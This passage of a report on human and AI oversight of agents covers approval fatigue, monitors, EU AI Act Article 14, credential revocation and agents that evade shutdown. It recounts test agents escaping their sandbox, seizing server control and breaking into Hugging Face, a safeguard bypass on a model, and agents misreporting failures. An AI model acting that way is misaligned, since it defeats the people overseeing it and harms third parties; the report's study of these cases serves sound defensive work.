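3. *Self-control.* The overseer must be able to make a decision and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their mind wanders, lacks it.
4. *Fitting intentions.* The overseer must want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who also has to check an AI system for unfairness may find that the two jobs conflict.

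According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. This is another reason not to blame Ana for approving an order on a screen that hides the price.

The four forms have different weaknesses:

| Form | Power to change the outcome | Access to the facts | Self-control | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving beforehand | Strong, if the agent really waits | Limited to what the request contains | Wears down as requests pile up | Ana wants the wheel, so she is inclined to agree |
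| Watching | None without a way to intervene | Detailed, but often too fast to follow | Hard to keep up for long | She used an agent to save time |
| Intervening | Ends once an order or message has gone out | Depends on noticing the problem in time | Needs only a short effort | She may not want to lose the work already done |
| Reviewing afterwards | Covers only acts that somebody can undo | Includes the result, but not always how it came about | She can choose a good moment | She has little reason to look if all seems well |

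The conditions can also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

### Approving each step

Most of the evidence about approvals comes from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People seem to look harder at a request that describes a whole job, although plans may also need changing more often. The 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive person would approve nearly all of them too.

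Anthropic also tested approvals directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew it was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests. The testers could see the command and had the power to refuse it, so they probably failed the self-control condition by not paying enough attention.

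The participants may also have cared less than real users would, because they worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify making automatic approval the default.

Real accidents suggest a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining how it would affect the user's files. Some reports involved both. The study looked only at failures, so it can't show how often approvals prevent them.

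B would therefore do better to send Ana one request than forty. The request should come just before the payment, name the shop, and state the full price, her spending limit and the delivery address.

### Watching and intervening

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how well people supervise an agent on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent, and they could skip a recording if they disagreed with the agent.

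In ten of the 16 tasks, people avoided the trick more often when they supervised the agent. They avoided it equally often in four and less often in two. The paper reports 14 improvements, but its figures show that four of those were ties. With the ticked box, for example, the share who avoided the trick rose from 33% to 80%. But each percentage is based on only about a dozen people.

Participants did better partly because they ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even if they hadn't spotted the trick. They noticed fewer tricks than when they worked alone, because they mostly looked at the part of the page the agent was working on. One participant admitted seeing only the product the agent clicked. If Ana watches her agent choose a wheel, she may catch a wrong price but miss a better wheel further down the page.

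Watching an agent helps even less when an attacker has taken it over. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% had felt confident about spotting AI risks. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and take little effort to check.

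As people gain experience, they approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

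Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users also interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

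People also supervise complex work less closely. When other companies' software used Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. A Claude model made these estimates, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

Many organisations limit how long agents can run on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This gives the overseer regular chances to act, but a shopping agent could easily use ten steps before it reaches a checkout.

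An agent can also stop and ask for clarification. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Such questions are useful, but the overseer then depends on the agent to ask at the right moment, and Alice's assistant did not.

### Reviewing the result

Finished work can look right and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden error. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

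They found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Many of those who missed an error did check the code, but in a general way that couldn't have revealed it. Ana would be doing the same if she opened the order page, read "order successful" and closed it. To check whether the agent had bought the right wheel, she would have to compare its size with the size printed on her tyre.

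Two other tasks contained an error that the automatic checks did catch. When a hidden error came right after one of these tasks, people caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes people careful only briefly.

Even a perfect review may come too late if the agent has already done something that can't be undone. Ana can return a wheel, but Jack Luo could not make people forget the dating profile his agent had published.

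### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

Staff at OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gives this account of what they noticed and did:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on the company's package server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
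- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders investigated and traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.
- On 4 July, the server failed under the agents' activity. After another alert the next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and added restrictions.
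- On 7 July, hacking tests resumed. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different weakness.

The staff had the power to change the outcome, since OpenAI could stop the test and did so on 20 July. They followed up the alert, so nothing suggests that they lacked self-control. Their intentions are harder to judge. A company that wants test results has a reason to let a test finish, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that this reason influenced the advice.

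Access to the relevant facts was the condition that failed. On 27 June, the responders knew roughly what the agents were doing but evidently not how dangerous it was. The nature of the test may have misled them, because agents in a hacking test are expected to do things that look like an attack. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or its significance, although two groups of colleagues had come across it.

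Sterz and colleagues wrote their conditions for an individual overseer. In a large company, one person may have the facts while another has the authority to act on them, so the company also needs a reliable way to connect them.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents later escaped by another route. A full investigation of the message board before the tests resumed would have had a better chance. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

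### The case for AI monitors

The main argument for letting a second AI system check an agent is that agents act too fast and too often for people to keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

Anthropic's auto mode monitors an agent by checking each action and blocking those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

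In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands (89.0%) and did not get worse as sessions went on. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share of blocked commands to just 89.6%.

Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which depends less on anyone noticing a problem.

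OpenAI reports from early experiments that its AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. But flagging alone might not have been enough, because a security tool had already raised an alert on 27 June and people decided not to stop the test. An AI reviewer that only reported to the same people would have left them with a similar decision, but one that could block actions by itself might have made a difference.

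A common objection is that a monitor only moves the oversight problem, because somebody must now oversee the monitor. If one company builds both the agent and the monitor, the two may share weaknesses. People may also get worse at overseeing agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of automation erodes the attention and skills that oversight needs, and that an agent's user must pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. They want developers to build in pauses for thought, and employers to rotate overseers and keep them in practice. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it is still uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

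Defenders of monitors can reply that people don't have to check everything. They can decide the cases that the monitor escalates to them and review a sample of the rest. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the first part of this using 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, C, and then tires:

*reliability after n requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

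If C is 25, the reviewer's reliability falls to 50% after 50 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. When this reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system escalated only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones, which is another reason not to escalate everything.

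These results follow from Turan's assumptions and aren't measurements of real people. If anything, the assumptions are generous about how much a reviewer catches. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh and 5% when they were tired, while the simulated reviewer catches 100% when fresh and 20% when tired.

Reviewing a random sample of actions works well for finding common mistakes but badly for rare ones. Suppose B's monitor allows a million actions a day, one in a thousand of them harmful. If B's staff review 500 at random, there is only about a 39% chance that the sample contains a harmful action. For a 95% chance, they would need to review about 3,000. B could learn more by planting fake dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, and counting how many get past both the monitor and the staff.

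So the reply is fairly convincing for frequent, reversible acts, such as buying a wheel. A rare act with permanent consequences needs a stronger safeguard, such as a fixed limit in ordinary software or approval from a person who gets few requests and has time to read them. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

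The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents count as AI systems under the Act and that their risk class depends on what people use them for. For example, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while Ana's shopping agent probably isn't.

Article 14 deals with oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to:

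- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Most of this list is about access to the facts and the power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues find little in it that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also think the warning about automation bias is out of place, because exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can do as much damage. Awareness may not help much anyway, since Dissanayake's participants knew the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden errors.

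Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for requiring overseers to understand a system's output without mentioning its input. This is a serious omission for agents, because an overseer who sees only that the agent chose shop X can't tell that hidden text on a review page caused the choice.

The Act divides the duty between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and must build in suitable oversight measures or identify ones for the deployer to carry out. More autonomous systems need stronger measures. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, and give them authority and support. Guda and colleagues conclude that an agent fails Article 14 if no person has the authority to stop it, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

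Article 14 is harder to comply with when the agent works on another company's site. Suppose a company's agent screens applicants and sends them invitations or rejections through another firm's job site. The company's overseer can ignore the agent's ranking and stop the agent, but can't take back a rejection that an applicant has already read, and can withdraw an unread one only if the job site allows it. The job site is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent, so Article 14 doesn't oblige it to help. Stopping the agent also might not leave things in a safe state if half the applicants have invitations and the rest have heard nothing.

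The company can still meet much of the duty by requiring a person to approve each rejection before the agent sends it, while the decision can still be reversed. This should satisfy Article 14 if the overseer has the time and information to disagree, but not if they approve forty rejections a day with a quick tap on each. Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents and that the technical standard for oversight was still a draft, so companies had to judge for themselves how much oversight was enough.

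### What the operator, the platform and the principal see

Oversight across sites is also harder because, as in Ana's purchase, no party sees everything that happens. The operator sees the agent's reasoning, the platform sees the effects, and the principal often sees neither.

Suppose Ana's agent orders the wheel from shop E, but the confirmation page fails to load. The agent wrongly concludes in its written reasoning that the order failed, so it orders twice more. B knows that Ana asked for one wheel, but the repeat attempts look sensible to it because the earlier orders appear to have failed. E sees three valid orders from a customer who may want three wheels. Neither has reason to think that anything is wrong, so Ana discovers the mistake when the parcels arrive.

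Company C can see even less. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which of the separate requests from a customer's software belong to the same agent session. When its models order financial trades, it can't tell whether the trades are carried out or only simulated. A monitor at C might therefore judge each of the three orders separately and find nothing wrong.

B's view is also limited because an agent's reports can conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues note. B should therefore check those reports against information from E.

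E could send B a machine-readable receipt for each order, and B could compare the number of wheels with Ana's request. E could also hold a second identical order until Ana confirms it on her phone. B would learn nothing about E's other customers, and E wouldn't need to read Ana's conversation with her agent.

This is harder to arrange for an agent that posts on forums or submits code, because there may be no order to confirm and no agreed way to reach its operator. In the Matplotlib case, Scott Shambaugh saw the agent's post but didn't know who its operator was. The operator could have corrected the agent, but said he hadn't seen the post.

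## Stopping an agent, including one with no known operator

With no operator to contact, Shambaugh could have stopped the agent only through something it depended on. Different parties usually control an agent's machine, model, accounts and money. In the case of Ana's shopping agent, at least six parties have some means of stopping it:

| Party | How it can stop the agent | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
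| Ana, the principal | Tell B to stop, withdraw her permission, cancel the card | Orders the agent has already sent |
| B, the operator | Halt the process and delete its keys | Sub-agents that run at other companies |
| C, the model provider | Refuse B's requests | The agent, if B's software switches to another model |
| The company that rents B its server | Turn the server off | Copies on other companies' servers |
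| D, the payment provider | Refuse to pay | Anything the agent can do for free |
| E, the platform | Block the account, cancel the order | The agent's activity on every other site |

B has the best control, because it can stop this agent and leave its other customers' agents running. If C closed B's account, that would stop the agents of all B's customers. D and E can act more precisely, but only within their own systems.

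An agent may also run in so many places that stopping one part has little effect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and moved their control channel between public services. Hugging Face had to fix the flaws the agents had used, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials.

### Revocation and the life of a token

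Revocation means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires. It often takes effect late when the credential is a signed token. When B's agent presents a token, shop E checks the signature and expiry itself, without contacting company F, which issued the token. This is fast, but E won't know if F has revoked the token. Suppose F issues a one-hour token at 10:00 and Ana withdraws her permission at 10:01. F can refuse to issue another token, but E will accept the existing one until 11:00.

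The Hugging Face case gives an idea of how much an agent can do in that time. The company recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes. That is an average of about 163 actions an hour over almost 108 hours. The period is longer than the break-in itself because it includes the agents' earlier work on other companies' systems. At this pace, an agent could take about 163 more actions with a token that stayed valid for an hour after revocation, or about 14 with one that stayed valid for five minutes.

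These figures assume that revocation comes just after F issues the token. If it comes at a random moment, the token has half its life left on average, so the figures halve. But an agent may work much faster than its average for a few minutes, and the number of actions is a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but together they led to a way in.

Shorter token lifetimes increase the load on F because agents have to fetch new tokens more often. A 108-hour task needs about 108 one-hour tokens or 1,300 five-minute ones. If a million agents rely on F, F has to issue about 280 tokens a second with one-hour lifetimes and 3,300 with five-minute lifetimes. F's failures also stop more agents when lifetimes are shorter. A ten-minute breakdown would stop about a sixth of the agents with one-hour tokens and all of those with five-minute tokens.

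E could instead check at every request whether the permission is still valid. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a signed permission that works this way, in a system that Kroehl's company runs. The sample permission lasts three months and includes an address where the recipient can check for revocation. If the address doesn't respond, the system refuses the request. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately, but anyone who can take that address offline can stop every agent that depends on it.

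Kroehl's sample also limits the agent to 20 actions an hour, so a token that kept working for an hour after it was revoked would allow only 20 more actions.

The best choice probably depends on the action. E could accept an hour-old token from an agent that is looking at wheels, but make a live check before taking an order. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends both short-lived credentials and narrow permissions, because the agents at Hugging Face relied mostly on exposed credentials once they could run code there. Narrow permissions are still useful when a stop comes too late, since revocation can't undo what an agent has already done.

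### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can order any of the parties in the table to act. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities.

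The order covered foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Access to Fable returned the next day.

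National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. It warns that such an order can also apply to automated requests to a model from agents and other software.

Open Fable sessions ended with an error, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, while new sessions in Anthropic's products ran on another model. Either could be a problem for an agent in the middle of a task. If Ana's agent had lost its model just after paying for the wheel, it might have stopped without recording the purchase, and she might have ordered a second one. If B's software had switched to another model automatically, the agent would have carried on almost without pause. So the suspension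 interrupted a lot of harmless work but would have been an unreliable way to stop any particular agent.

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* blames gaps in identity checking for turning a targeted order into a blanket shutdown, but those gaps are only part of the problem. To check nationality, Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents from a vast number of users, and an agent has no nationality of its own. If an American company's agent answers a French customer, Anthropic sees only the company's account and would have to rely on the company to know whom the agent was serving.

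A narrower control took time to build. Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable, which suggests the shutdown prevented little. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though the government lifted the order after the new classifier was ready.

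Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern. A law on emergency shutdowns should at least require the government to state its evidence, set an end date and consider a narrower measure first. It could also let agents finish or safely abandon tasks they have begun, unless the danger is immediate.

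### Open-weight models on private machines

An order to Anthropic works because Anthropic runs its own models. But anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) of an open-weight model, and Biometric Update notes that nobody can recall them once they have left the developer's control.

Suppose somebody runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model on a home computer, and the agent starts publishing insults about volunteer programmers. The model's developer has no account to close, and no hosting company can turn off the machine. A few hours of further training may also have removed the model's safeguards. Each website can block the agent's account, but the agent can register on another site. An email provider could do more by closing the address the agent uses to register.

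The computer is still in somebody's home, however. If a website has recorded its network address, a court may be able to make the internet provider name the customer, and the police can then seize the machine. This is slow, and it may fail if the operator routes the traffic through other countries. But the agent still has an operator, and once someone finds that person, the agent is as easy to stop as any other program.

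### Wallets and sealed hardware

Some agents are built so that their own developers can't stop them. Such an agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds the wallet's private key can spend the money, so the agent's software creates the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The agent's passwords can stay there too. The hardware can also produce an attestation of the code it is running, so anyone who has read the code can check that nobody has changed it.

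Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 developers, founders and researchers and analysed ten public talks for *Trustless Autonomy* to find out why people build these agents. The main reason was distrust of people and centralised companies. Cryptocurrency investors worry that a project's founders will sell their coins and disappear, and one interviewee said that people don't expect this when an agent holds the keys. Another liked that an agent can carry out a group's policy without someone getting up at 3 a.m. to sign a payment. The interviewees were known developers and people they recommended, so the study shows what some enthusiasts hope for but not how many share those hopes.

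These agents can attract money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own Twitter account, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, later considered a charitable trust to hold its assets, with trustees who would guide the chatbot's development.

The investors' trust is partly misplaced, because sealed hardware stops people from taking the money but doesn't stop the model from making bad decisions. Spore.fun is an experiment in which agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and create successor agents. One interviewee said attackers flooded a Spore.fun agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. The operator of an ordinary agent could correct this, but the developer of a sealed one may be unable to intervene.

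Hu and colleagues see a dilemma in kill switches, which would let people stop a faulty agent but would also give somebody the control that the builders wanted to remove. A reasonable compromise would be for the builder to give keys to five people and let any three of them freeze the agent, without letting them spend its money. One interviewee proposed something similar. Spore.fun automatically stops an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. This removes unpopular agents, but a profitable fraud would keep running.

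Most of these agents are less independent than they sound. One interviewee said that most collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or their access to other services. Another pointed out that the models usually run elsewhere and that the agents deal with people on ordinary platforms. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a wallet doesn't free an agent from human control, because operators can still shut down its model or servers. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) places self-funding agents among the rarest designs so far. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that pay for and extend their own operation a near-term possibility. This seems right because the parts already exist, although an agent must also earn enough to cover its costs.

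### Decentralised identifiers and ERC-8004

An agent without a known operator can still have an identifier. Suppose shop E also runs a marketplace, and such an agent wants to sell bicycle parts there. Using the methods described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, the two could proceed as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a private key and a public key, and derives an identifier from the public key. This is a decentralised identifier, or DID. No company has to approve it.
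2. The software publishes a short document with the public key and an address for reaching the agent. It usually does so on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers store and check, which makes later changes very difficult.
3. An issuer, such as an auditor or insurer, checks something about the agent and signs a statement about it, called a verifiable credential. It might state that the agent has insurance for its sales.
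4. The agent sends E its DID and the credential. E looks up the public key and authenticates the agent by asking it to sign a random message.
5. E checks the issuer's signature and looks in a revocation registry, a public list of credentials that issuers have withdrawn.

The DID only lets E recognise the same key holder next time. Everything else depends on whether E trusts the credential's issuer. If the insurer revokes the credential it issued, E can turn the agent away. Nobody can revoke the DID in the same way, because nobody issued it.

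ERC-8004, a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, adds three public registries. Hu and colleagues summarise them:

- **Identity** lists agents so that others can find them.
- **Reputation** collects feedback from an agent's clients.
- **Validation** covers checks on an agent's work. Checkers might put down money that they lose if they report a false result, or a TEE might attest to the agent's code.

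The rest of the agent's work takes place outside the blockchain. Developers can choose weaker checks for ordering a pizza than for a medical diagnosis.

None of the registries can switch an agent off. A negative entry warns only people who look it up, and only until the agent changes its identifier. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that blockchains can provide lasting identifiers, payments and records but can't make an agent trustworthy or settle who is legally responsible for it.

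### Reputation and deposits

Changing identifiers is easy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* assumes that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. If E's marketplace treats newcomers like everyone else, an agent with terrible reviews can return under a new DID and lose nothing. It can also create fifty DIDs and use each one to praise the others. Kroehl's protocol tries to detect such groups by examining who endorses whom, since independent participants should not all belong to one tight cluster.

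E could also restrict newcomers, for example by allowing them only five open orders. This would make starting again harder for a cheat, but honest newcomers would face the same restrictions.

A deposit makes a new identity cost money directly. Assume that buyers pay the agent in cryptocurrency and can't reverse the payment. Before the first complaints arrive, the agent could take €400 from each of 20 buyers and send nothing, for a gain of €8,000. Let *G* be this gain, *D* the deposit, and *p* the chance that E proves the fraud and keeps the deposit. If the agent keeps its gain in any case, cheating loses money on average only if

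*p × D > G*

If E catches four frauds in five, *p* is 0.8 and the deposit must be more than €10,000. With a deposit of €5,000, the agent gains €8,000 and loses €4,000 on average, so fraud is still profitable. The agent can then pay a new deposit under a new DID and repeat the fraud.

An agent with a good record has more to lose. If rebuilding its reputation would cost €6,000 in lost profit, a deposit of just over €4,000 is enough, because together the two losses exceed €10,000. E could therefore ask newcomers for the full sum and return part of it as their records grow.

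Reducing the amount an agent could steal is often cheaper than raising its deposit. If E limited the agent to five open orders, the agent could steal at most €2,000, and a deposit of just over €2,500 would deter it. E could also hold each payment until the buyer confirms delivery, which would leave almost nothing to steal.

A €10,000 deposit costs an honest seller €500 a year if the money could earn 5% elsewhere, and a student with one agent may not have €10,000. E must keep the money until buyers have had time to complain, or the agent could withdraw it and disappear. Someone must also decide whether a complaint is true, so the marketplace again needs an authority that everyone trusts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes committing the money before the agent acts, because in automated finance a single bad decision can empty a fund before anyone votes on a penalty.

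The formula also depends on somebody weighing the gain against the loss. A fraudster who runs agents for profit may do this, as may an agent whose goal is to make money, but an agent that follows planted instructions or misunderstands its task does not. For such an agent, the deposit is useful mainly as compensation. It is even less suited to an agent that defames someone, because the operator may gain no money while the victim loses a great deal.

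### An agent that outlives its owner

The dead bicycle dealer's agent, which kept reselling parts, ran on a server that its hosting company could have turned off. Suppose he had instead run it in sealed hardware, on a network where strangers rent out their machines for cryptocurrency. The agent uses a downloaded model, and the key to its wallet exists only inside that hardware. The wallet holds €3,000 and hosting costs €200 a month, so the agent can run for 15 months without selling anything.

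Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, observe that such an agent can't die. It freezes when it can't pay, but anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later. The paper is speculative design, so it explores what could happen without measuring how likely it is.

The dealer's children can prove the death with a certificate, but they don't have the key that controls the agent. The owner of the machine the agent runs on can unplug that machine, but the agent may have paid to run a copy of itself elsewhere. Stopping the blockchain itself is hardly realistic. In 2016, halting The DAO, a single faulty program on Ethereum, required a disputed change to the whole network.

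It would be much easier to isolate the agent. E can close its marketplace account, and suppliers and couriers can refuse its orders, which would stop it from selling brake cables. If it keeps its money in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value follows an ordinary currency, the company that issues the coin may be able to freeze the money. An agent that only trades cryptocurrency doesn't need couriers, but it may still depend on data feeds and on coins that a company can freeze.

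Hu and Fangting imagine a 2035 standard that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry recorded the owner's death, the heir could claim the agent. If no heir came forward, a community would vote on a new owner. They point out that thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, that an heir would have a reason to want the owner dead, and that an agent could inherit itself by hiring people to pass identity checks on its behalf. Each defence against these problems would require more officials and checks, which blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

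An expiry date would avoid the need to prove anyone's death. The dealer could have set the agent to stop unless he signed a renewal every 90 days with a key that only he held. His agent would then have shut down within three months of his death. A long illness might also have stopped it, but he could have prevented that by giving a second key to someone he trusted. The limit has to be in the code before the hardware seals it, and a builder who wants an unstoppable agent will leave the limit out.

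The dealer's estate should be first to answer for the agent, because he released it without a way to stop. His children should not have to use their own money to pay for an agent they had never heard of. If they learn of it and take its profits, however, they effectively become its operators. The same should apply to a stranger who knowingly tops up its wallet. A company that sold him the software without an expiry date should share the cost, since it could foresee that some customers would die. E and the stablecoin issuer should be responsible only for failing to act after someone has shown them evidence of fraud. A buyer who lost €400 before anyone noticed may still find that the estate has no money left, and would then need the compensation fund.

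## What cybersecurity standards cover and leave out

A company with ordinary security practices would probably not lose track of an agent as the bicycle dealer's family did. Its list of accounts would include the agent and the employee responsible for it, and an administrator could close the account when that employee left. Security standards describe how to do this, but most are written for cases where one organisation issues the identities, owns the systems and keeps the logs.

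### One organisation in charge

Suppose company B also uses an agent internally to match suppliers' invoices with deliveries. B controls every system involved, so it can apply the standards in full.

B's shopping agent goes beyond the systems B controls when it opens shop E's website. B can still give the agent its own identity, keep its permissions narrow and change its keys often. But B can't make E recognise that identity, record it with the order, or close an account the agent opened there.

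SPIFFE, which gives each running process a short-lived credential, has the same boundary built in. Each identifier starts with a trust domain such as company-b.example, which usually represents one organisation, followed by a path such as /shopping-agent. Any system in B's trust domain can check the credential using the domain's public keys. Two organisations can check each other's credentials if they first agree to exchange these keys. B might make such an agreement with the payment company D, which it uses every day, but is unlikely to make one with each of ten thousand shops.

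SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, lets one system create, change and delete accounts in another. When B hires someone, its staff directory can use SCIM to open accounts in the payroll and travel services, and close them when that person leaves. B could manage agents in the same way. But SCIM normally connects B to services that already have a contract with it, and E has no reason to let a stranger create accounts on its system.

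Some security practices designed for employees need to change for AI agents, even within one company. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, planned to extend its list of identity risks to agents but found that they needed a separate list, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. An agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and its owner can make many copies of it. Kantara also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change but its permissions stay the same. An annual account review may be enough for employees but would miss most of these changes in agents.

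The standards that cover outsiders were written with people in mind. SP 800-63, the US government's guidelines on digital identity, covers how an online service checks who its users are. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of comments from companies and other groups, finds a consensus that these guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

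### NIST's concept paper

SP 800-63 comes from NIST, the US standards agency, whose publications many companies follow voluntarily. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, would build examples in its laboratories with products already on sale and publish a practical guide.

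The concept paper lists five areas of interest. They look quite different for B's invoice agent and for an unknown agent that visits shop E:

| Area of interest | B's invoice agent, inside B | An unknown agent at shop E |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: telling agents from people | B gives the agent its own identifier | E may take the agent for a customer |
| Authorisation: granting rights and enforcing them | B's systems refuse requests outside the agent's task | E can enforce its own rules but doesn't know the agent's limits |
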